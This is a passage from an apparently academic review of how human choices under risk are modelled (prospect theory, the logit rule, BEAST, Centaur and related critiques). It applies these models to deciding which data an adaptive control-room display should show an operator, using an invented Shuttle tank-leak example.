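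In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) pointed out that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that mistakes became rarer as people worked through them. Even among participants who made no mistakes, the average valuation of the mirrors was wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, and errors in valuing mirrors still correlated with errors in valuing lotteries. This defence is only partly convincing, because a few careless answers can shift an average in that direction.

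A larger study, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), avoided the problem of the answer scale by having people choose between a certain amount and a chance of $30. The certain amount was $1 above or below the gamble's average equally often, so someone who cared only about averages would take it half the time. In one version of the main experiment, people filled in a table of what each option could pay before they chose. They took the certain amount 74% of the time when the alternative was risky. When the alternative was a riskless sum that they had to calculate, they took the plain amount 55% of the time. They did so 71% of the time when their table showed that they had mistaken the calculated sum for a gamble, and 53% otherwise.

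The researchers then ran a version closer to Oprea's, with 1,200 new participants. Reminding people that the riskless tasks involved no risk reduced their preference for the plain amount from 60% to 53%, but hardly changed their caution in the risky tasks. With the reminder, people still got 27% of the riskless choices wrong, so the sums were difficult, but their mistakes no longer favoured the plain amount by much. This is fairly strong evidence that people dislike risk itself, at least in simple gambles. It does not show that their risky choices are free of mistakes, and Bernheim and colleagues found that their own checks missed many errors in the riskless tasks.

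Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, objected to Oprea's conclusion on different grounds. Kahneman and Tversky derived these patterns from general features of perception, such as the way people judge temperature by comparison with what they are used to, and never described them as rational or as confined to risk. On this view, difficulty helps explain why people misweight probabilities, and finding the same errors without risk supports prospect theory.

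For a display manager, the cause of an engineer's caution matters when the display changes how difficult the calculation is. Vista-II showed engineers a list of possible actions ranked by expected utility, so they did not have to calculate it themselves. The list should remove most of the caution if it comes from the difficulty of the calculation, but an engineer who dislikes risk may still halt when continuing is ranked first.

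Dong and Mononen's model subtracts a penalty for difficulty from expected utility. In its simplest form, the penalty depends on how many different outcomes an option has. This can explain Allais's choices, because A has one possible outcome and B has three, while C and D have two each. The model also implies that wording can change a decision. Suppose an operator puts the probability of a leak at 0.30, so that continuing has an expected utility of 70 and halting 66. Suppose also that a second possible outcome lowers an option's value by 5. Both actions have two outcomes, so the penalties cancel and she continues. If the screen describes both results of halting as "safe abort", and she values that at 66, halting no longer has a penalty. She then halts, because halting is worth 66 and continuing is worth 65.

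### Whose utilities?

So far the operator has had the same utilities as the gold-standard model. The trainers who worked with Horvitz and Barry described different preferences for experienced and less experienced operators, but the published account does not specify the differences. Fear of blame is one plausible difference. The institution considers halting a good burn because of a broken sensor a tolerable waste and values it at 60, but a trainee who expects a reprimand for it might value it at 20. Halting is then better for the trainee only when the probability of a leak is above one half, instead of one third.

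The trainee who half understands the trend plot puts the probability of a leak at 0.43. A model with the institution's utilities predicts that this trainee will halt. With the trainee's own utilities, continuing is worth 57 and halting about 46, so the trainee continues. The full evidence supports that choice, but the trainee makes it only because the fear of blame offsets the mistaken belief. Training that removed the fear but not the misunderstanding would make the trainee's decision worse.

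### Acting without comparing options

In all the theories above, the operator compares at least two actions. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fireground commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average, to study how people decide under severe time pressure. The interviewers went through a difficult incident with each commander and asked about every point at which he could have acted differently. At about 80% of the 156 decision points, the commanders had recognised the kind of fire they were facing and known what to do about it without comparing options.

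*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a fire commander who sees no smoke at the front of an apartment building, but through a side window finds fire in the basement and the laundry chute. He sends crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They report that it has already passed the second floor, and smoke begins to pour from the eaves. He realises that the fire has climbed the chute to the top of the building, calls for another unit, and switches his crews from fighting the fire to searching for residents. It is hard to find a moment when he weighs the consequences of a fixed list of options, and even his goal changes as he learns more.

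Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes the process as follows:

1. The person recognises the situation as a familiar type. This tells them which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do.
2. They imagine carrying out the usual action in the present circumstances.
3. If it seems to work, they do it. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the action or imagine the next most typical one.
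4. If events contradict what they expected, they reconsider what type of situation it is.

The model makes some predictions that expected utility does not. An operator takes the first action that seems good enough, so the order in which actions come to mind matters. Suppose that after the low reading, halting has an expected utility of 72 and switching to a backup configuration has one of 85. Someone who maximises expected utility switches, but an operator who thinks of halting first and sees nothing wrong with it halts. Small changes in probabilities or utilities should also have no effect unless they change how the situation looks to the operator. The trend plot should matter mainly when it contradicts what the operator expects. A wave in the plot, for example, gives an operator who has recognised "a leak" a reason to think again, because tanks do not leak in waves.

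The interviews are weaker evidence for these predictions than an experiment would be, because the commanders described their thoughts long after the event and could easily have forgotten a quick comparison. Recognising a situation may also include some sense of how likely and how bad the outcomes are. The model is also harder to quantify, because it requires a list of the situations an operator can recognise and the actions that each one brings to mind.

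### Do trained experts maximise expected utility?

The classic defence of expected utility is that people can choose as if they had calculated it. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage compared the decision maker to an expert billiard player, whose shots a physicist could predict with equations that the player has never learned. Practice and feedback have removed the bad shots. A flight controller who has worked through hundreds of simulated failures might similarly choose the action with the highest expected utility by recognising the situation, particularly if the training's designers had weighed the outcomes carefully. Klein's model would then describe how the controller decides, and expected utility would still predict the decision.

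In a 2005 study by John List and Michael Haigh, professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade broke the independence rule less often than students did when facing Allais-type choices. When Oprea gave undergraduates more intensive training and five times the usual stakes, the fourfold pattern in their lottery valuations weakened substantially but did not disappear.

Other studies of professionals count against the defence. Haigh and List found in a separate experiment that traders showed more loss aversion than students when they saw the results of their bets frequently. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, physicians chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When they saw the results as survival rates, 84% chose surgery, but only 50% did when they saw the same results as death rates. Expected utility cannot explain that difference, because the outcomes and their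 probabilities were identical.

Traders and physicians seldom rehearse the exact decision they will face, but flight controllers do so constantly, so expected utility may model controllers better than it models the other two groups. Horvitz and Barry assumed that it was good enough for experts but reported no test, and said that studies of operators with different levels of training would be useful. The billiard-player argument is weakest for failures that nobody has practised, because the controller has no familiar action to recognise and has to work out what to do from the readings on the screen.

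## Turning a model of beliefs into probabilities of actions

To calculate EVDI, a display manager needs the probability of each action the operator might take, which a belief model does not supply. Horvitz and Barry described two ways to estimate these probabilities. Both start from the operator's predicted beliefs and a trainer's estimate of the operator's own utilities, which together determine how good each action looks to the operator. The first assumes that operators try to maximise expected utility, so the action that looks best has a probability of 1. The second, which they considered more conservative, assumes only that an action becomes more likely as its expected utility rises. They gave no formula for that increase and reported no data on how well either assumption predicts what operators do.

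The choice of formula matters in the invented leak case, for the trainee who half understands the oscillating trend. With only the low reading on the screen, this trainee puts the probability of a leak at 0.60, so halting has an expected utility of 72 and continuing has 40. Adding the trend lowers the probability to 0.43, and the expected utilities become

halt = 0.571 × 60 + 0.429 × 80 = 68.6

continue = 0.571 × 100 + 0.429 × 0 = 57.1

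Someone who maximises expected utility halts with either display, so the EVDI of the trend is 0. But the trend cuts the advantage of halting from 32 points to 11.4, and a real trainee who feels less sure about halting may sometimes continue.

The conservative assumption allows for this. Continuing now looks better than it did and halting looks worse, so the probability of continuing rises. It stays below one half because halting still looks better. The EVDI of the trend is 26.7 times the rise, so it is between 0 and 13.3. That range is too wide to determine whether the plot is worth the time it takes to read.

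### The logit rule

The most common formula for the conservative assumption is the logit rule:

p(A) = exp(EU(A) / T) / Σ exp(EU(B) / T)

where EU is expected utility, the sum runs over all the available actions, and T is the temperature. Near zero, the best action is almost certain. At very high temperatures, every action is about equally likely. With two actions, only the difference in expected utility matters:

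p(continue) = 1 / (1 + exp((EU(halt) − EU(continue)) / T))

At a temperature of 10, the trainee continues with probability 1 / (1 + exp(3.2)) = 0.04 after the low reading alone, and 1 / (1 + exp(1.14)) = 0.24 after seeing the trend as well. The EVDI of the trend is therefore 5.4. At a temperature of 5, the two probabilities are 0.002 and 0.09, and the EVDI is 2.4.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a rule of this kind from an assumption about choices alone, namely that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. If an operator is three times as likely to halt as to continue, that remains true after engineers add a backup configuration to the list. Each option can then be given a "strength" such that its probability is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. Using exp(EU / T) as the strength gives the logit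 rule.

The economist Daniel McFadden based the rule on random utility in the 1970s. In this account, people always take the action that feels best at the moment, but the feeling is the expected utility plus a random error. The error might come from a lapse of attention or from some consideration the model leaves out. Suppose that the errors for different actions are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer upper tail:

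p(error < x) = exp(−exp(−x / T))

The logit rule follows in three steps:

1. Convert each action's felt value into a waiting time, w = exp(−felt value / T). The action that feels best has the shortest wait.
2. With Gumbel errors, the chance that w is longer than s is exp(−s × exp(EU / T)). This is also the formula for the wait until an event that happens at random, at an average rate of exp(EU / T).
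3. When several such events race, the chance that a particular one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

Gumbel errors are popular because they lead to a simple formula. There is no psychological reason to expect them in particular. Normally distributed errors lead to similar predictions for two actions, but those predictions have to be computed numerically.

### Fitting the temperature

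Researchers usually fit the temperature by finding the value that makes people's recorded choices most probable. Suppose trainees who put the probability of a leak at 0.43 go through this screen 20 times in a simulator, and halt 15 times. Halting is three times as common as continuing, so the best temperature solves

exp(11.4 / T) = 3

which gives T = 10.4. When the records cover many different screens, a computer tries different temperatures and keeps the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the action the person took). A model that predicts the best action with certainty cannot pass this test. The first time someone does anything else, the model has given that action a probability of zero, and the penalty is infinite.

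The temperature is in the same units as the utilities, so doubling both leaves every prediction unchanged. A temperature from an experiment with small sums of money therefore cannot simply be copied into a model of a control room.

Mistakes in the belief model also distort the fitted temperature. Suppose trainees always maximise expected utility, and 30% of them understand the trend fully and continue, while the rest halt. A designer who thinks they all put the probability of a leak at 0.43 would fit a temperature of 13.5 to this split. At that temperature, the designer would predict that 9% of trainees continue after seeing only the low reading, when in fact none would. The designer would also calculate an EVDI of 5.7 for the trend, although the true value is 8. Better information about what trainees understand would improve this model more than a better estimate of the temperature.

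### When two actions are nearly the same

Luce's assumption about ratios fails when two options are near duplicates. In the standard example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The logit rule gives each option a probability of one third, so the predicted chance of driving falls from a half to a third, even though the new bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less.

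The same thing can happen with a list of emergency actions. Suppose the operator can halt the burn by closing either of two valves, with the same result, and the designer enters these as separate actions. At a temperature of 10, the trainee's probability of continuing after seeing the trend drops from 0.24 to 0.14, and the EVDI of the trend drops from 5.4 to 3.1, although nothing about the trainee has changed. Vista's list of four actions included two backup configurations, which an operator might regard as versions of one option.

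In random utility terms, the mistake is to give the two ways of halting independent errors, because whatever makes one feel attractive at a given moment probably makes the other attractive too. McFadden and others developed the nested logit model to handle this. It groups similar actions and allows their errors to be correlated, so exact duplicates count only once and the trainee's probability of continuing returns to 0.24. The designer still has to decide which actions to group.

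### Acting on a single diagnosis

The logit rule assumes that the operator weighs both states, even if only roughly. An operator may instead settle on one diagnosis and act as if it were certain. A simple model of this draws one state at random, using the operator's beliefs as the probabilities, and picks the best action for that state. William Thompson proposed a similar rule for medicine in 1933, in which doctors assign patients to a treatment in proportion to the probability that it is the better one.

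Continuing is best if the sensor is faulty and halting is best if the tank is leaking, so the probability of continuing equals the trainee's belief in a sensor fault. This probability is 0.40 with the low reading alone and 0.57 with the trend as well, which gives an EVDI of 4.6. The rule violates even Horvitz and Barry's conservative assumption, because after seeing the trend the trainee is more likely to continue than to halt, although halting has the higher expected utility.

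In an experiment by Aina and Schneider, many participants adopted one explanation and dropped the other, which makes this kind of behaviour plausible. However, participants most often adopted the explanation that fitted best, whereas this rule sometimes picks the less likely one. The rule also ignores the stakes. Under this rule, an operator who believes there is a 5% chance of a leak would continue 95% of the time, even if continuing with a leak would destroy the Shuttle.

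When the operator draws more than one state, the stakes affect the choice again. An operator who imagines five cases and takes the action with the highest average utility across them halts if two or more are leaks. The trainee's probability of continuing would then be 0.09 with the low reading and 0.29 with the trend. The EVDI is 5.4, the same as for the logit rule at a temperature of 10, so errors in valuing the actions and a small mental sample can lead to similar behaviour.

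### Is the trend plot worth showing?

If reading the trend plot takes long enough to lower every utility by 4 points, the rules lead to different decisions about whether to show it to this trainee.

| How the trainee chooses | Chance of continuing with the low reading | Chance of continuing with the trend as well | EVDI before reading cost | After reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 |
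| Logit rule, temperature 5 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Logit rule, temperature 10 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 5.4 | +1.4 |
| Acts on one drawn state | 0.40 | 0.57 | 4.6 | +0.6 |

Under the logit rule, the plot is worth showing at temperatures between about 7 and 30. Below that range, the trainee almost always halts, and above it the choice is so random that evidence makes little difference. No temperature gives an EVDI above 5.7. If the penalty for reading the plot were 6 points, hiding it would be better under every rule in the table, so the designer would not need to know which rule was right.

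Simulator runs can help to choose between the rules where their predictions differ. In 20 runs with only the low reading on the screen, the predicted number of continuations is about eight if the trainee acts on a single diagnosis, about one under the logit rule at a temperature of 10, and zero if the trainee maximises expected utility. Temperatures of 5 and 10 are harder to tell apart. With the trend on the screen, the logit rule predicts about two continuations in 20 runs at a temperature of 5 and about five at 10, and chance variation could easily obscure that difference.

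The EVDI also depends on the trainee's utilities. If the trainee fears a reprimand for halting a good burn, and values that outcome at 20 instead of 60, the trend changes the better-looking action from halting to continuing. The EVDI then rises from 0 to 26.7 for someone who maximises expected utility, and from 5.4 to 15.7 under the logit rule at a temperature of 10. Because the logit rule has no sudden switch between actions, small errors in the estimated utilities affect its predictions less.

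### A tournament of choice models

Researchers have compared rules like these most thoroughly on choices between gambles. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, analysed CPC18, an open tournament whose data covered 694,500 choices by 926 people across 270 pairs of gambles. People chose 25 times from each pair they were given, and after the first five choices they saw what both options had paid. Competitors received the results for 210 pairs and had to predict how often people would choose each option in the other 60.

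After the tournament, the organisers compared several theories on choices that people had made before seeing any results. The theories included prospect theory, which transforms values and probabilities in the ways Kahneman and Tversky described, and the priority heuristic, which compares the worst outcomes first and considers other features only if those are too close. The organisers measured the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people who chose an option. The square root of this measure gives the typical error in the predicted share.

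| Theory | Squared error | Typical miss | Squared error with machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority heuristic | 0.238 | 49 points | 0.038 |
| Prospect theory, best option always chosen | 0.141 | 37 points | 0.023 |
| Prospect theory with a logit rule | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.019 |
| BEAST | 0.010 | 10 points | 0.009 |

Adding a logit rule to prospect theory reduced its squared error by 86%. Part of the improvement arises because squared error penalizes a prediction of certainty even when it identifies the popular choice. If 70% of people choose a gamble, a theory that gives it a probability of 1 has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement is still relevant to a display manager, because EVDI also depends on probabilities. The fitted sensitivity was 0.25, which corresponds to a temperature of 4 on a scale where winning 10 shekels is worth about 8.

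Plonsky and colleagues also measured a theory's accuracy by the number of people a researcher would have to watch before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the theory did. This number was about 1 for prospect theory without randomness, 7 for the version with a logit rule and 15 for BEAST.

### How BEAST works

BEAST stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". In this model, a person judges each option by adding three things together: a best estimate of its average payoff, some random noise, and the average of a few imagined outcomes. The noise is smaller when the choice is easy. The person imagines outcomes in one of four ways:

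- **Unbiased:** outcomes come up as often as their real probabilities imply.
- **Equal weighting:** every possible outcome is equally likely to come up.
- **Sign:** the person considers only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and ignores its size.
- **Pessimism:** the worst outcome comes up.

After the trainee sees the trend, the best estimates favour halting by 11.4 points. Suppose the trainee imagines a single outcome and there is no noise. An unbiased draw produces a sensor fault 57% of the time. A fault favours continuing by 40 points, which outweighs the best estimates, so the trainee continues. If the draw produces a leak, the trainee halts. A pessimistic trainee compares the worst result of continuing, 0, with the worst result of halting, 60, and also halts.

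BEAST therefore combines the averaging in expected utility with the single diagnosis in the state-drawing rule. The imagined outcomes also make it more likely to choose the option that is usually better, even if the other is better on average. That tendency could be dangerous. An operator who has continued through a hundred sensor faults without trouble may come to favour continuing even when the small chance of a leak should rule it out.

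The comparison in the table was not quite even. The organisers had fitted BEAST to extra data, including choices people made after seeing results and choices with unknown probabilities. But BEAST's main assumptions concern the effects of experience, so choices people made before seeing any results should have suited it least. Plonsky and colleagues suggested that it did well because people do not fully understand or believe the odds they read, whereas the older theories assume they do.

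The winning entry in the tournament was a machine-learning program that took as input BEAST's predictions, the details of each gamble, and separate measures of the tendencies behind BEAST, such as how often one option beats the other. Leaving out either BEAST's predictions or the separate measures made the program less accurate. An entry based on BEAST without machine learning came second and was not significantly worse, while the only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth out of 20. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), concluded that theory can help even when data are plentiful, and even when the theory alone predicts badly.

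### Learning from ten million choices

A language model trained on records of human choices might predict actions directly from the display, a task that Horvitz and Barry found too laborious for experts. Given a description of the screen, it could return a probability for each action without separate estimates of beliefs, utilities or temperature.

The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built from the language model Llama 3.1 and describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and any feedback, and trained the model to predict the choices but not the rest of the text.

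Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people left out of its training data. It assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.64 to the choices people made, compared with 0.56 for Llama without the extra training and 0.57 for the psychological models designed for each experiment. Centaur outperformed those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also outperformed them when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a task that had two in the training data.

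Centaur's input for each of these predictions includes the person's earlier choices, which help predict the next one because most people behave consistently within an experiment. Relying on them could be a serious weakness for display design. Suppose that trainees who have halted in the last few exercises usually halt again. A model that has learned only this habit would predict their actions well, but its predictions would be the same with or without the trend plot, so every EVDI would be zero.

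### Does Centaur use what people saw?

Several critics argued that Centaur relies on such shortcuts. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the specialised models without any description of the task, and that in other tasks it did worse than those models once it could no longer see the earlier choices. In four tasks, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that followed the order would no longer match the original participants, but Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. When given only the sequence of choices, it still beat those models in two. However, Liu and Ding had picked the four tasks on which Centaur did best, and every change made it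 less accurate.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explained why good predictions can be misleading. In one of their tasks, one of two options is rewarded more often, and halfway through the two swap. A model that expects people to repeat their last choice predicts most trials correctly but misses their switches. If that model plays the task itself, it never adapts to the swap. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play from its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that had become worse. Its play also differed from people's in a task about when to explore an unfamiliar option, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play in that task.

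*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that accurate prediction does not explain how people think. The lack of an explanation matters a great deal for psychology but less for a display manager, which could use an unexplained model as long as the model predicted the effect of changing the display.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) provides the best evidence against the shortcut argument. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data as Centaur, then tested eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the text removed. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the accuracy with the full text.

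| What the model could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders such as "a shape" in place of what people saw and the feedback they got | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices | −0.26 |

The models therefore depended heavily on what people had seen. Xie and Zhu's finding held for the two of their tasks that Oh and Gobet rechecked, but not for the average experiment. The negative scores may exaggerate the loss, because a model that merely lacked information should do no worse than guessing. The placeholders may have confused models that had not been trained on them.

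Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion at predicting the choices of new people in familiar experiments. Their results were less encouraging for new situations. In 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 models trained on human choices beat the best language model without that training.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), written by many of Centaur's creators, found that Centaur predicted choices in new tasks better than the language model it came from, by about 0.28 standard deviations. The paper did not repeat the critics' tests, and its result is compatible with Oh and Gobet's because the two studies used different comparisons. It also found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant usually makes it worse at predicting people. A designer who asks an ordinary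 chatbot what an operator would do may therefore be starting with the wrong kind of model.

### Choosing well and predicting people

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested seven models that anyone can download on 24 established psychology tasks. Four were System One decision models, a newer kind of program that returns a probability for each permitted option without writing out any reasoning, which makes it fast enough for a live display.

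The models that performed best on a task did not always predict people's choices best. In a card-sorting task, people have to discover an unstated rule from feedback and notice when it changes. A decision model called Nox sorted more cards correctly than the other six models, but it gave people's choices an average probability of 0.21, which is worse than the 0.25 from guessing among the four options. The average was 0.26 for Minitaur, a smaller relative of Centaur, and 0.43 for a simple learning model that researchers had fitted to 300 other people doing the same task.

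Another of Hou's tasks shows that a model can score well on average while failing to respond to circumstances. People chose between two options, one of which they knew less about. When they had six choices left instead of one, they were 10 percentage points more likely to try the less familiar option, since they had more time to use what they learned. The models' predictions changed by less than 3 points. Yet Minitaur's overall accuracy was almost as good as that of a model fitted to the task. The comparison included only six people, but it measures how much behaviour changes with the situation, which is what EVDI requires.

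*HumanDec* (2026) reports a related problem in predicting people's answers about images. One decision model predicted these answers better than the model it was based on, and kept that advantage even without the images. Part of its success therefore came from having learned which answers people tend to give. Designers can check for this by removing the display from the model's input. If the predictions hardly change, the model is useless for choosing between displays.

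### From gambles to operators

The case for predicting probabilities instead of a single action should carry over well from gambles to control rooms. People vary their answers even to simple questions about money, and operators' mistakes in reading gauges and judging faults add more variation. The best formula and its settings are less likely to carry over. The CPC18 participants were mostly students who earned about $11 and chose between two options. In most problems, they could read the probabilities on the screen. Operators have to work out the probabilities, often have more than two actions to choose from, and may have practised the emergency many times.

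The best method can depend on how a gamble is described. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied how people chose between gambles in 1,000 pairs described in words. An option might be described as consistent but unlikely to pay a large reward, for example. A language model trained on these choices had a squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.040 for a method that used a language model to extract BEAST's main features from the descriptions. With numerical gambles, the combination of BEAST and machine learning still did better than the language model. A control room operator reads some information as exact numbers, such as a pressure, but has to interpret other information, such as the shape of a trend.

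Predicting a particular operator may be harder still. In a second part of CPC18, competitors had to predict the choices of 30 individuals, given each person's choices in 25 other problems. None of the 12 entries beat the simple assumption that each individual would do what the average person did in the same problem. Binz and colleagues (2026) also found that giving language models a participant's age, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to their predictions. Operators might differ more than these participants did, because training changes what they know as well as what they prefer. The simple assumption worked in CPC18 because at least 90 other people had faced each problem, but few control rooms have that many records of one emergency.

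There is too little data to train a large model on operators' choices alone. The logit rule is a sensible starting point because it has only one number to fit, the temperature. Trainers could run the same few emergencies with and without an extra plot, and fit a separate temperature for each level of training. The model must match how often trainees halt and also predict how much the plot raises or lowers that rate, so trainers should hold out some of the runs with the plot to test it.

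## Changing the display to suit the operator: tests and objections

A display manager with a model of the operator can intervene in several ways, listed here from the least alteration to the most. It can highlight true data (as with Vista-III's coloured items), add or hide true data, time or withhold its advice, narrow the list of actions, or show data that it has altered. Stronger interventions can correct larger errors, but they also do more harm when the model of the operator is wrong.

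### What a good fixed display can do

An adaptive display ought to do better than a well-designed display that is the same for everyone. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe a display of the second kind in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. They built it in a US Navy research programme that began after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. It was designed for the two officers who decide how a ship responds to approaching aircraft. Under stress, these officers mixed up aircraft with similar track numbers and forgot whether a plane had been climbing or descending. The new display showed each aircraft's past path, the planned responses and when they were due, and the evidence for and against the current assessment of the aircraft. It put the most urgent aircraft first, but it had no model of the individual officer, and the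 designers deliberately avoided filtering the data.

Eight expert teams each ran four simulated peacekeeping missions in a balanced order, two with the new display beside their usual system and two without it. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft early and midway through a mission, but not late. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The experiment could not separate the effects of the display's parts, but it shows that ordinary good design can help experts a great deal. If researchers compare an adaptive display only with a poorly designed one, they may therefore credit adaptation with gains that a fixed redesign would also have produced.

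### Choosing which true data to show

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, introduced assistive state estimation, which uses a belief model to choose what a person sees. It works as follows:

1. The software estimates the state of the world from all the data it has.
2. For each observation it could display, it predicts what the user would believe after seeing it.
3. It displays the observation that should bring the user's belief closest to its own estimate.
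4. When the task is over, the user tells the software what the goal was. The software works out how someone who knew the true state would have pursued that goal, and adjusts the belief model to make the user's actions as probable as possible.

"Closest" here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities match. If the software gives a leak a probability of q and expects the user to give it p, then

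divergence = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

In the invented leak case, q is 0.11 given the full evidence. The table applies the method to the trainee who half understands the trend plot.

| On display | Trainee's belief in a leak | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Low reading | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Trend | 0.11 | 0 |

The method would hide the low reading and show only the trend. The trainee would then continue the burn, but would again hold the correct belief only because they didn't know about the low reading. If a colleague mentioned the low pressure, the trainee's belief would jump to 0.43 and they would halt.

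Unlike EVDI, the method needs no utilities to choose a display, so it can help an operator whose current goal is unknown. But it treats every false belief as worth correcting, even one that would not affect any decision.

Step 4 has a weakness in high-stakes work. The software assumes that the probability of an action is

p(action) = Σ p(action | state) × belief(state)

where the first factor describes someone who knows the state. This is the same as the rule in which an operator draws one diagnosis and acts on it, and it ignores the stakes. A trainee who puts the probability of a leak at 0.43 and maximises expected utility halts every time. The formula would explain those halts best by a belief in a leak close to 1. The software would then try to correct a much larger error than the trainee had made.

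Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people, 11 of them men, who each did four tasks. In two of the tasks, the software chose among true observations to show them. In the first of these, people identified handwritten digits from images revealed one row at a time, and the software chose the order of the rows. Averaged over the whole process, people were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% when the rows came in random order. The difference was statistically significant, but Reddy and colleagues called it insubstantial. People did much better with the software's order than with rows revealed from top to bottom, but this is a weak comparison because the top of a digit image is often blank.

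In the second task, users had to reach a goal on a small grid without seeing their own position. The researchers gave them a map with a third of the objects left off. At each step, a line of text named one object in front of the user. An assistant that did not account for the missing objects kept naming ones that users could not place. The full method learned from users' movements that these objects did not help them, and it named others instead. With this method, users reached the goal significantly faster than without help.

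That result shows the method can find a gap in someone's knowledge, at least when the researchers have created the gap and the model has only one number to learn. Each person's data were too noisy to learn from alone, so the software pooled them with data from earlier participants. Participants always used the learned version last, because the software needed their data before it could help, so practice could explain some of the gain.

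Because nobody could check whether the participants' beliefs had improved, Reddy and colleagues ran a further test with simulated users, who could take in only one object at a time as they walked through a scanned house. All of them reached their goal with assistance, compared with 73% without it. The geometric mean of the probability they gave to their true location rose from about 0.18 to 0.49. But the software had been given the simulated users' exact belief model, which no real operator could supply.

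### When to advise, and how much

Adaptive software can also withhold a recommendation it expects to be redundant. Steyvers and Mayer (2025) justify this in *When not to help* by arguing that people stop listening to advice they do not need. In their model, a user follows advice with a probability called engagement. By default, each piece of redundant advice cuts engagement by 30%, and advice that prevents a mistake restores 30% of what is missing.

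Suppose a fully engaged operator gets three unnecessary recommendations. Engagement falls to 0.7³ = 0.34. If a hard problem follows that the operator alone would get right 30% of the time, correct advice raises that only to 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.3 = 54%. If the software had stayed silent earlier, the operator would certainly have followed the advice and been right.

In a simulated run of 100 decisions, users decided correctly 91% of the time when the software planned when to withhold advice, compared with 85% when it always advised and 77% when it never did. The advantage of planning disappeared when users were right only 70% or 80% of the time in familiar situations, because the best plan was then to advise constantly. All the users were simulated, the advice was never wrong, and the rules for engagement were assumptions that Steyvers and Mayer had not yet tested on people.

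A recommendation can also be too complicated to check in the time available. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, who had earlier simulated help for forgetful users, studied software that proposes changes for a person to accept or reject. They extended the logit rule with a penalty for distance, meaning how far the proposal departs from the current state:

p(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × distance²)))

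Here κ sets how consistently the person chooses, and ρ sets how hard they find large changes to evaluate. If κ is 1, ρ is 0.5 and the gain equals the size of the change, a person accepts a change of size 1 with probability 0.62 and one of size 3 with probability 0.18, although the larger change is worth more.

The software has to estimate ρ from people's answers. The answer to a small proposal provides little information, because almost anyone might accept it. With these numbers, the response to a proposal of size 3 is far more informative than the response to one of size 1, even though the person will probably reject the larger proposal. The planning method therefore looks two proposals ahead and takes into account how each answer would change the estimate of ρ.

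In simulations where large changes were hard to evaluate, this method led users to their preferred result in 51.5% of runs. A method that also learned about the user, but planned only one step ahead, did so in 21.5%. When evaluation was easy, the method offered no gain. Proposing something partly to learn from its rejection may be reasonable in a writing program, but it would be a poor use of a flight controller's attention during a burn. Any such learning should therefore happen in a simulator.

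In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence and its uncertainties without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed that people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people without help. People who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from those without help in how much evidence they needed.

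The researchers separated these effects with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of real themes a person accepts and F the share of false ones, and let Z convert a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −0.5 × (Z(H) + Z(F))

Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 alone and by 0.34 with an explanation. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not protect against this shift.

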